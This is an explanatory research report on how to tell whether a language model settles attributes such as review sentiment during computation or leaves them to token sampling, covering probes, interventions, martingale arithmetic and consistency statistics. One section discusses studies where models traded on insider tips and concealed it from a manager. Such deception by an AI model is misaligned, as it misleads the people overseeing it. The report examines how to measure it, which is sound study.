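# Whether a language model's high-level choices are made during generation or left to token sampling, and how to test the difference

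## What it means for a model to decide, or to leave a choice to sampling

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A program around the network picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating these steps produces whole texts, such as letters, stories or computer code. In this report, an *attribute* is a property of the finished text as a whole, which may not be stated in any single word. Examples are whether a restaurant review is favourable or hostile, whether a story's main character is a boy or a girl, and which answer a long calculation reaches.

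A language model usually picks each token with a random draw from the probabilities its network computes. The network could make a warm review and a hostile one equally likely, and the draw could determine which one the reader gets. Researchers often ask how a model "decides" on an attribute such as tone, which suggests that the network's computation selects the attribute at a stage that a careful enough search would find. That may not be true when the attribute depends on the draw.

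Amir Zur describes this difficulty in the Pr(Ai)2R Group's *Evaluating and Understanding Generative LLMs*, an undated account of nine months' research. Zur planned to find which part of a language model fixes the sentiment of a restaurant review by copying internal activity from one run into another. This relied on the unstated assumption that the model chooses the sentiment, which Zur questions: "who says that the model really makes these decisions?" In the worst case for the analysis, positive and negative reviews are equally likely and "all decision-making is delegated to sampling the next token". Zur therefore trained the model to write more consistent reviews before looking inside it.

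### How a model writes

Specialists call the fragments *tokens*. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. At each step, the model works from a *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The network turns the prefix into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer. From the last layer's activations, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

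Up to this point nothing is random. In the next step, called *sampling*, a separate routine draws one token according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the prefix and repeats the cycle until it draws a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes this process as a probability distribution over next tokens and a sampling function that takes that distribution and a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the prompt and the full list of random numbers are fixed, the output is fixed too.

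A toy example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how sampling works. The prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the vocabulary has only four words. Their scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A random number below 0.44 gives "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and higher numbers give "your" or "that". If the number is 0.60, the text becomes "So long and thanks for the", and the network computes its next probabilities from that longer prefix, with no way to go back and choose "all".

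*Temperature* is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
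| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes *greedy decoding*, in which the program always takes the most probable token, here "all". The same prompt then gives the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that such text tends to be generic and repetitive, while plain sampling picks too many odd, improbable words. Most systems therefore sample at some adjusted temperature.

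These settings can mislead observers about whether a model has decided something. Simmons imagines a model that answers a request to flip a coin with "Heads" at probability 0.51 and "Tails" at 0.49. Under greedy decoding it would print "Heads" every time, and someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that it had made a firm choice. Because the two probabilities are so close, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise the probability of "Heads" only to about 0.60, though the same setting raised "all" from 0.44 to 0.95.

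Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that a greedy run stopped halfway and restarted greedily from there must reproduce its original ending. This happens because greedy decoding is deterministic, so the unchanged answer is not evidence that the model had committed to it by the halfway point.

### One prompt, three models

The prompt "Write a review of your dinner at the Harbour Grill" doesn't indicate whether the dinner was good. If someone runs it a hundred times at temperature 1, the share of favourable reviews estimates the *outcome distribution*, which is the probability of each value of an attribute (here, favourable or unfavourable) when generation continues from a given prefix. The prefix can be the prompt alone or the prompt plus any number of generated words.

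With one model, 98 of the hundred reviews are favourable. The opening words and the dishes differ from run to run, but sampling hardly ever changes the sentiment. The sentiment is an attribute *settled by the prompt*. Talk of a decision fits this case best, though the decision may be a minimal one. The model might praise any restaurant because training left it with a general tendency to praise, or something about the name "Harbour Grill" might tip it towards praise. Only a comparison across prompts would distinguish these explanations, since both are consistent with the count of 98.

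A second model produces fifty favourable reviews and fifty hostile ones. Half of the hundred open with "Sadly" and half with "Finally". Only 3% of continuations after "Sadly" are favourable, compared with 97% after "Finally". The sentiment was therefore undecided when the prompt ended and almost settled one word later. The rest of the review usually matches the first word because that word is now part of the prefix, from which the network computes all later probabilities. A token whose draw sharply changes the outcome distribution in this way is called a *forking token*.

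Forking tokens occur in real models. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that a single token can dramatically change the rest of a text, and found cases in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven kinds of task. Some of these tokens were as ordinary as a space. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 would make a 10% profit. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, so the right answer was a 3% profit. Then it wrote "Now, we can calculate the" and sampled the word "loss". Until that token, the 114th in the response, the correct answer was still a plausible outcome. Afterwards the outcome distribution shifted heavily to "3% loss",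 which the model went on to answer.

A third model also writes fifty favourable reviews out of a hundred, but no single word settles the sentiment as "Sadly" does. Suppose each review makes nine remarks, on things like the soup, the waiter and the noise. Each remark is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, independently of the others, and the majority sets the review's tone. A favourable first remark raises the chance of a favourable review from 50% to about 64%. Because the sentiment depends on the tally, there is usually no good answer to when the model chose it.

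There is no sharp border between an early fork and a slow accumulation. Even with the nine independent remarks, about a quarter of the reviews are tied at four all before the last remark, which then decides the outcome. Real remarks are also unlikely to be independent. After complaining about the soup, a model is continuing a text that already complains, so small early leans probably grow, and a slow drift may start to look like a fork. The evidence from reasoning problems points towards forks. *Forking Fast* (2026), a later study of how to tell real jumps from sampling noise, reports that with large numbers of continuations, the outcome distribution is smooth at almost all positions and changes suddenly at a few. Those outcomes were final answers, however, and one word can change the result of a calculation more easily than it can change the tone of a review.

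For both fifty-fifty models, the attribute is *left to sampling*, meaning that its value differs between runs of the same prompt because the runs drew different tokens. A count taken only at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish the two models.

If the prompt is "Write a hostile review of your dinner at the Harbour Grill," nearly every review will be hostile, just as nearly every review is positive from the model with the cheerful default. But here the user made the choice and the model carries it out. Zur considered using explicit prompts like this to escape the worst case, but saw that the analysis would no longer bear on when a decision gets made, "only when it gets applied". A search inside the network would trace how the word "hostile" in the prompt affects the review's wording, which is reasonable to study but a different question. Zur's Pr(Ai)2R Group project instead used a hint,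 an earlier review whose sentiments the model was to carry over to another restaurant.

### Reading and altering activations

Counting outputs measures only the network's behavior. Three further methods examine its activations, and each depends on those activations containing information about the choice.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. A researcher records the activations at a chosen point in many runs, labels each run by how its review turned out, and checks whether the classifier can predict the labels of runs left out of training. If it can, the information is present at that point, though the network may not use it.

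*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations during generation to push the output towards an attribute. To make reviews more favourable, for example, a common method is to take the average activations from runs that produced favourable reviews, subtract the average from runs that did not, and add the difference as the model writes new reviews. If these become more favourable, the added vector had a causal effect, although the model may never produce such a vector without steering.

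An *interchange intervention* replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another, to test whether the attribute carries over. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the input being processed the "base" and the input that supplies the replacement values the "source". If the source prompt leads to a hostile review, the base prompt leads to a favourable one, and the transplanted activations turn the base prompt's review hostile, then those activations carry the sentiment. Many researchers call this operation activation patching, but a review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), also uses that name for swapping in zeros, averages or random noise.

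Geiger and colleagues developed their theory for deterministic networks and left out probability. For a language model, the theory therefore covers how the next-token probabilities are computed, but not how a token is sampled from them. An intervention can show what changes the odds of "Sadly" against "Finally". When the odds are even, sampling determines which word appears, and the activations at the end of the prompt contain no finished choice that an intervention could transplant.

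### Why the answer matters

Researchers who confuse the two cases can waste effort or misread their results. Suppose the first word a model samples settles whether its review will be favourable or hostile. A researcher who looks for the review's sentiment in the activations at the end of the prompt will find no difference between the favourable and hostile runs. A few words later the activations will differ clearly, and the researcher may take that difference for the model's decision, when it could simply reflect that the text now begins with "Sadly".

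The same mistake affects claims about what a model *prefers*, and it matters more there because some of those claims concern deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a thought experiment in which a machine tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it will trade and conceal the trade. A test that looks only at behaviour would label those runs deceitful, even though nothing in the machine selects concealment for what it achieves. Shkolnikov calls the corresponding error with language models "selection misattribution". It means reading a sampled output as the model's preference when the scores favoured the truthful answer and sampling happened to produce the false one.

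The example refers to an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader with an insider tip and examined what it told its manager. They sampled at temperature 0.9, and the text the model had already written influenced what it wrote next. Shkolnikov argues that we cannot distinguish a prior intention from the effects of chance and the model's own earlier text using the transcripts alone. The proposed remedy is to compare the model's scores for admitting and for denying the trade before any token is sampled.

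Ranking token scores works when a word or two determines the report. A restaurant review has no single token whose score measures its sentiment, so the nearest equivalent is the outcome distribution, which takes many continuations to estimate. The ranking is also a crude measure when scores are close. If "Heads" scores 51 and "Tails" scores 49, "Heads" ranks first, but few people would say the model prefers heads.

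The model still influences choices left to sampling, because it computes the odds. A model that writes hostile reviews 70% of the time differs in a stable and measurable way from one that writes them 30% of the time. If the false report to the manager comes up in one run out of five, the manager has reason to worry whatever the mechanism. But these frequencies cannot show that, in a particular run, the model had already settled on hostility or lying before the token that made the difference was sampled.

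## What follows from the mathematics of generation

To find when a particular review became hostile, we can track pₜ, the probability that the finished text has the attribute, given the prompt and the first t tokens. For the Harbour Grill review, p₀ is the probability of a favourable review given only the prompt, and p₁ is the probability after the first token. The last value is always 1 or 0 because a finished review is either favourable or not. These probabilities depend on both the model and the temperature.

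### Before the first token

Suppose someone runs the prompt a hundred times. Every run starts from the same text and the same weights (the numbers the network acquired in training), and nothing in the network's own computation is random. The activations at the end of the prompt are therefore identical in all hundred runs, whether the restaurant review that follows is favourable or not. A probe that reads those activations will make the same prediction every time. If fifty of the reviews turn out favourable, the probe will be correct in fifty of the hundred runs, whatever its design.

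A probe trained across many prompts can still do well, because p₀ may be 0.9 for one restaurant and 0.2 for another, and the activations contain whatever the network uses to compute the difference. Such a probe predicts the odds for each prompt, but it can't be used to determine the outcome of an individual run.

The same reasoning applies at every later token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as stateless, which means they carry no memory from one token to the next apart from the text. In practice the software stores earlier activations to save time, but it could recompute them from the prefix and get the same values. Two runs that share a prefix therefore share their activations, and differences between runs of the same prompt come from the token draws. The best possible forecast from the activations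 after t tokens is therefore pₜ.

### Rounding

One exception is that the same prompt sent twice may get slightly different token scores, depending on how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The computation repeats exactly if the batch is identical.

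Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws that could explain it. They ran four models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of thought. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups with a coarse 16-bit number format, but did not vary with a 32-bit format.

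Rounding changes a greedy output only when the two leading tokens are close in probability. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in the second. An attribute that depends on such a near-tie could differ between runs even at temperature zero, because of rounding rather than random sampling.

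In principle, a probe could therefore pick up a rounding difference at the end of the prompt. Researchers can prevent this by processing the prompt once and starting every run from the stored activations. They can also use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this approach for one widely used server program. The rest of this section ignores rounding.

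### How the probability moves

Each token that the sampler might draw next would lead to its own value of pₜ₊₁. The average of these values, weighted by the token probabilities, is the present value:

pₜ = Σ (probability of token v) × (pₜ₊₁ if v is drawn)

In the model whose reviews open with "Sadly" or "Finally", the average chance of a favourable review after the first token is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.5, the same as before it. A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. If the chance of a favourable review were going to rise on average over the next ten tokens, it would already be higher now. The chance may fall steadily during a particular review, but rises in other continuations of the same prefix offset this on average.

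The property also determines how much movement there must be. The final value is 1 with probability p₀ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p₀(1 − p₀). The distance from p₀ to the final value is the sum of all the steps along the way. Squaring that sum gives the square of each step, plus products of pairs of different steps. Every product averages zero, because the later step has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier one was. Only the squares remain:

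p₀(1 − p₀) = E[(p₁ − p₀)²] + E[(p₂ − p₁)²] + … + E[(pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²]

Here E means the average over runs and n is the maximum length. A review that ends sooner contributes no further steps.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this identity to test whether people revise their forecasts rationally. In the paper's example, someone watches two fair coin flips and forecasts the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin shows tails, the forecast drops to 0 and the squared movement is 1/16. If it shows heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. No single run totals 3/16, because the identity holds only on average.

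Unlike a person's forecasts, which may fail this test, a language model's true pₜ always passes it. Estimates of pₜ can still fail, because estimation error looks like movement. If a researcher estimates each pₜ near 0.5 from a separate set of 30 continuations, error alone adds about 0.017 to each squared step. Over 200 tokens that adds more than 3 to the total, while the true total is at most 0.25.

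The identity lets us measure how much each token draw contributes to the choice. A draw's share of the variance is its expected squared step divided by p₀(1 − p₀). In the "Sadly" model, the first word moves the probability up or down by 0.47, which accounts for 88% of the variance, and the rest of the review accounts for 12%. In the model that writes nine independent remarks and follows the majority, the first remark accounts for 7% and the ninth for 27%. When p₀ is 0.98, the expected squared steps add up to only 0.02 because the outcome is nearly settled before any token is drawn.

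A researcher can also compute the expected squared step at a single prefix, which is the variance of pₜ₊₁ across the possible next tokens. It measures how much p is likely to change with the next token, before that token is sampled. It would be large at the word "loss" in the bookseller's sum, for instance.

### The same account in bits

Variance is one way to measure uncertainty, and *entropy* is another. For a yes-or-no attribute, the entropy in bits is

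H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy before a draw, minus the expected entropy after it, is the average information that the token supplies about the attribute. Because the attribute has no entropy left when the text is complete, these amounts add up to the entropy at the start:

H(p₀) = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

where Iₜ is the information from token t, given the tokens before it. That both measures balance is no coincidence. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, proved that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected information gained whenever the two measures come from the same decision problem.

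The first word of the "Sadly" model accounts for 81% of the one bit of entropy but 88% of the variance, because entropy gives more weight to the last stretch from near-certainty to certainty. Entropy also works unchanged for attributes with many possible values, such as the final answer to a calculation, whereas variance requires tracking a separate probability for each possible answer and adding up the results.

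### A hidden coin

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out completely. A fair coin lands on 1 or 0 before any text exists. Each token then copies the coin, except that with probability ε it shows the opposite. Suppose the attribute is whether a very long text consists mostly of 1s. The majority in such a text almost certainly matches the coin, so pₜ is the probability that the coin landed on 1, given the first t tokens.

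Suppose those tokens include a ones and b zeros. If the coin landed on 1, the probability of exactly that sequence is (1 − ε)ᵃεᵇ. If it landed on 0, the probability is εᵃ(1 − ε)ᵇ. Both sides of the coin were equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

pₜ = (1 − ε)ᵃεᵇ / [(1 − ε)ᵃεᵇ + εᵃ(1 − ε)ᵇ]

Dividing through shows that only the surplus of ones over zeros matters. The next token is then 1 with probability (1 − ε)pₜ + ε(1 − pₜ). (The formulas printed in *The Free Transformer* appear to exchange 0 and 1, which does not affect Fleuret's argument.) With ε = 0.1, the first few values are:

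| Tokens so far | pₜ | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first token moves the probability by 0.4, so it accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25, or 64%. The second token accounts for 14%, the third for 12%, and all the others together for 10%. In general, the first token's share is (1 − 2ε)². The first token fully determines the outcome when ε is 0, but its share falls to 16% when ε is 0.3, with the rest spread over later tokens.

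A language model that learned this process perfectly would produce the same sequences with the same frequencies, but by a different mechanism. In the original process, the coin is flipped before any tokens are produced, and the tokens reveal the result. The trained model has no coin. Its first token is itself the random draw, and p₁ reaches 0.9 because the later probabilities depend on that token. The difference is clearest after a 1 and a 0. In the original process, the coin's result is still fixed, and the text will return to favoring that side. The model is back at even odds, and its later draws will determine which side the text favors.

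Reading the texts wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and neither would the curve of pₜ, which is the same for both. The network's determinism does distinguish them, because its activations at the end of the prompt are identical in every run and so can't contain the result of a coin flip that differed between runs.

### Are tokens the only decisions?

Fleuret concludes that when a decoder (the standard design for language models) generates text, "its only decisions are the choices of the tokens themselves." A decoder trained on a mixture of positive and negative film reviews would generate both kinds well without ever explicitly deciding to write a negative one. It would infer from the words generated so far which kind of review was under way, and continue accordingly.

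Fleuret sees drawbacks in this arrangement. The network has to keep inferring something that could have been stored as a single value, and a few odd or contradictory tokens may make it infer wrongly. Concepts such as sentiment also form only because they help predict tokens, which could be a weakness on unfamiliar material. The Free Transformer therefore gives the network its own random values to use. These drawbacks are an empirical matter, since the rules of probability allow any distribution over texts to be broken into next-token steps. For the hidden coin, the network needs only a running count.

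A decoder could still plan even though the argument is right about where chance enters. Suppose the activations at the end of the prompt already represent outlines of two reviews, one that opens with "Sadly" and complains about cold soup, and one that opens with "Finally" and praises the chowder. The network gives the two words equal probability, the sampler draws one, and the network follows the matching outline. This model has planned both reviews and left the choice between them to sampling.

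Simmons's analysis of a simulated coin toss is consistent with this account. Simmons treats a real coin as being in a heads-causing or tails-causing state before the toss, though onlookers can't tell which. When a language model gives "Heads" and "Tails" equal probability, the random number used to sample the token takes the place of that hidden state. The number comes from outside the network, but the network can still prepare for either result.

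The curve of pₜ cannot show whether such outlines exist, so evidence of planning has to come from the activations. A model that matches its training data perfectly must give each token the probability it has in the data, so every pₜ is the same whether the network plans ahead or works word by word.

Much of the disagreement is about what "decision" means. Fleuret counts an activation as a decision when it depends on a random value. The model that praises the Harbour Grill 98 times out of 100 therefore makes no decision about sentiment at the end of the prompt, because its activations there don't depend on a random value, but most people would say this is the model that has decided.

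Fleuret's argument does establish the narrower, more useful claim that a standard decoder can settle an open question only through the tokens it samples. Whenever the odds shift from even to nine in ten, a token in the text accounts for the shift. That token need not be in the review the reader sees. A model that writes a chain of thought first may sample the words "I'll make this one negative" there, and p will be close to 0 before the review begins.

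### The random numbers as an input

In Simmons's account, the output follows from the prompt and a list of random numbers. This is a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that compute some of them from others. Researchers can use it to answer two questions. To find out what the model tends to write for a changed prompt, they run that prompt with new random numbers. To find out what a particular run would have produced if its prompt had been different, they run the changed prompt with the original run's random numbers. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and use the word *counterfactual* only for the second question.

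The answer to the second question depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the random number 0.75 gives "the", whose interval runs from 0.44 to 0.77. If a changed prompt halves the probability of "all" and raises the other three in proportion, the interval for "the" runs from 0.22 to 0.68, and 0.75 gives "your". The word changes even though "the" became more likely and the ratio of its probability to that of "your" stayed the same.

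The *Gumbel-max trick* avoids this oddity. For each token in the vocabulary, the program draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a fixed bell-like curve, and adds it to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. As McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues explain in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), this selects every token with exactly its softmax probability, and the program can store the random numbers and replay them. If the random numbers for "all" and "the" are 0.2 and 0.7, their scores of 1.2 and 0.9 become 1.4 and 1.6, so "the" is chosen, provided the other two tokens have lower totals. With the same random numbers, a new prompt that raises the score of "all" by 0.1 doesn't change the choice, but one that raises it by 0.5 changes the choice to "all".

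Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved the general rule that, with the noise fixed, the outcome changes only if some alternative has become more likely relative to the original outcome.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that output frequencies alone cannot determine which sampler to assume, since different samplers can produce the same frequencies but different counterfactuals. This is less of a problem for models that researchers run themselves, because they can read or replace the sampler's code. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, already uses the Gumbel-max method. For a text of unknown origin, researchers still have to assume a sampler.

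Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a story about a captain with "either a happy or a sad ending". It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and used the method to regenerate the rest with the same noise. The story stayed the same for a while, then diverged, and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. One story proves little, but changing only the name turned a sad ending into a happy one, which suggests that the prompt had not firmly settled the ending.

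Keeping the noise fixed can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. The same researchers had Llama generate fictional census records, then switched each person's sex while keeping the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Yet the median income of the original men and women was identical. Similarly, a small change to the Harbour Grill prompt could reverse the sentiment of many individual reviews while the number of favourable ones stayed at fifty.

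Sampling from different models with the same random numbers separates luck from differences between the models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine a tester who unknowingly compares two copies of the same model. The copies will sometimes disagree if they use separate random numbers, but never if they share them. On standard tests with real models, sharing the random numbers gave the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

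Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and collected 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. They had no record of the sampling noise behind those sentences, so they sampled noise values that would have led the original model to write each one, and replayed them through the edited model. It wrote Rome in 54.6% of cases and still wrote Paris in the rest. The edit had made Rome more likely, but often not by enough to change the outcome when the noise favoured Paris. Other parts of the sentences changed too, which makes it harder to attribute the effects of altering activations to a single attribute.

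Holding the noise fixed is much less useful once a changed run has gained or lost a word. The program attaches noise to positions in the text, so from then on the stored noise applies to different tokens than it did in the original run.

Even so, replaying noise can correct a misleading feature of the variance shares. In the nine-remark model, the ninth remark's share was almost four times the first's, although all nine count equally towards the majority. The shares measure when the outcome becomes predictable, so the ninth remark's share is larger because it comes last. If a researcher redraws the noise behind one remark and keeps the rest, the review's sentiment flips only when the other eight remarks are tied and the new remark differs from the old. This happens 14% of the time for both the first remark and the ninth. In the "Sadly" model, redrawing the noise behind the first word flips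 the sentiment nearly half the time.

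## Sampling the same prompt many times

Replaying random numbers requires control over the sampler, but anyone who can use a model can run one prompt repeatedly and count how the outputs turn out. The count estimates p₀, the probability of a favourable review before the first token. Researchers often summarise it as *consistency*, which is how often separate outputs to the same prompt share the same value of an attribute. To measure it for the Harbour Grill reviews, a researcher would:

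1. Fix the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature and the other sampling settings.
2. Draw n outputs, each in a fresh conversation so that none can influence another.
3. Label each output favourable or hostile, by hand or with a classifier.
4. Compute the majority share (the fraction of outputs with the commoner label) or the pairwise agreement (how often two outputs have the same label).
5. Compare the result with what a coin toss would give.

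If p is the probability of a favourable review, two independent reviews are both favourable with probability p² and both hostile with probability (1 − p)². The expected pairwise agreement is therefore p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.5, 82% when p is 0.9 and 100% when p is 0 or 1.

### What ten outputs can show

Suppose the sentiment really is a coin toss and the researcher draws ten reviews. Ten reviews form 45 pairs.

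| Split | Chance of this split from a fair coin | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 44% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 47% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 53% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 64% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 100% |

If you flip a fair coin ten times, the more frequent side comes up about 6.2 times on average, because an imbalance in either direction raises the majority share above half. About three in four sets of ten flips have a majority of 60% or more, so a 60% majority in ten samples is not evidence of a preference. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, repeats each comparison ten times and treats a majority share of 0.5 as chance, when it should use 0.62. The error has little effect because the study's threshold is 0.95.

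Pairwise agreement does not have this bias if the researcher compares each output only with the other outputs, as in the table. For fair coin tosses, it averages exactly 50% over many sets. Substituting the observed share for p in p² + (1 − p)² would reintroduce the bias, giving an average of 55% for sets of ten fair tosses.

Ten favourable reviews out of ten are strong evidence against a fair coin, which would give a unanimous set once in 512 tries, but weak evidence that the prompt has settled the sentiment. If the model writes hostile reviews at a rate q, the probability of ten favourable ones in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.26. At 95% confidence, the rate of hostile reviews could therefore be as high as 26%. It takes 59 unanimous reviews to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. A single hostile review among ten raises the limit to 39%.

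Unanimous samples are also weaker evidence when many prompts are tested. Someone who samples 500 prompts ten times each should expect about one prompt to produce the same choice all ten times, even if the model picks randomly between two equally likely options.

### Errors in the labels

These calculations assume correct labels. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of reviews correctly, whatever their sentiment. If a model writes only favourable reviews, all ten will be labelled correctly about 60% of the time, so a fully settled attribute will often look slightly unsettled. Errors that mostly go in one direction can make an attribute look more settled than it is. If a classifier recognises every favourable review but mistakes a fifth of the hostile ones for favourable, the measured share of favourable reviews will be 60% when the true share is 50%. A classifier that labels every text favourable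 would make any model look perfectly consistent.

A researcher can correct for this by running the classifier on texts with known labels. If it recognises a share a of the favourable texts and a share b of the hostile ones, the observed favourable share is ap + (1 − b)(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (observed share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the lopsided example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (1 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for studies in which a language model does the labelling.

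The same problem arises when the classifier compares outputs in pairs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on judging whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a classifier recognised similar pairs at that rate, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree with itself only 87% of the time.

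Some reviews may not reveal the writer's opinion, so they need a third label, "not mentioned". If all three labels are equally likely, chance agreement between two reviews falls to 33%, and the most common label's average count in ten outputs falls to 4.9. But the labels are seldom equally likely. If 80% of the reviews express no opinion and the rest split evenly between positive and negative, pairwise agreement is 66%, even though the sentiment is random whenever it appears. Dropping the reviews that express no opinion corrects this but shrinks the sample. If only four of ten reviews express an opinion, all four will agree by chance one time in eight.

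More options also widen the gap between the chance of any one answer and the average share of the most common answer when choices are random. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) ran each of their medical dilemmas ten times and found that the most common answer had a median share of 63% to 84%. They compared this with 20%, the chance of any one answer on a five-point scale. In ten random draws from five equally likely options, the most common answer has an average share of about 38%, and their models were still well above that.

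Agreement between samples from one prompt sometimes needs to be compared with agreement across different prompts, rather than with the 50% expected from coin tosses. If a model praises 90% of all restaurants, two reviews of different restaurants will agree 82% of the time. If two reviews of the Harbour Grill also agree 82% of the time, the model's general tendency to praise restaurants is enough to explain it.

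*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a related criticism of research that found language models' creative writing strikingly uniform. That research compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but answers to the same prompt are bound to be somewhat similar. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the earlier study's threshold for near-identical answers.

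### Temperature

Greedy decoding hides near-ties, as in Simmons's coin flip. If "Finally" has a probability of 51% and "Sadly" 49%, and that word determines the sentiment, switching from temperature 1 to greedy decoding raises pairwise agreement from about 50% to 100%. Ten greedy runs count as one observation, so the 26% limit doesn't apply to them.

Some researchers nonetheless treat repeatable greedy output as evidence about the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used greedy decoding and took its stable rankings of values to reflect "genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". But under greedy decoding, a 51:49 preference would be just as stable as a 99:1 preference. The study also worded each pair of values in five ways, which gives better evidence because the model's answers can differ between wordings even without random sampling. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025)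 notes that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Temperature has a large effect on some models and none on others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reran the experiment with the insider tip on seven models, running each one 300 times at each of eleven temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Its choice varied even at temperature 0, probably because of rounding on the servers. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never traded illegally at any temperature.

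*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives another example of choices that barely changed with temperature. It used a chi-squared test to compare how often each of four models chose each value at three temperatures. If the answers had been independent random draws, the statistic would have averaged 18, but the four results were between 1.1 and 5.9. The counts were more similar across temperatures than chance would readily explain, as they would be if the prompts had determined most of the individual answers.

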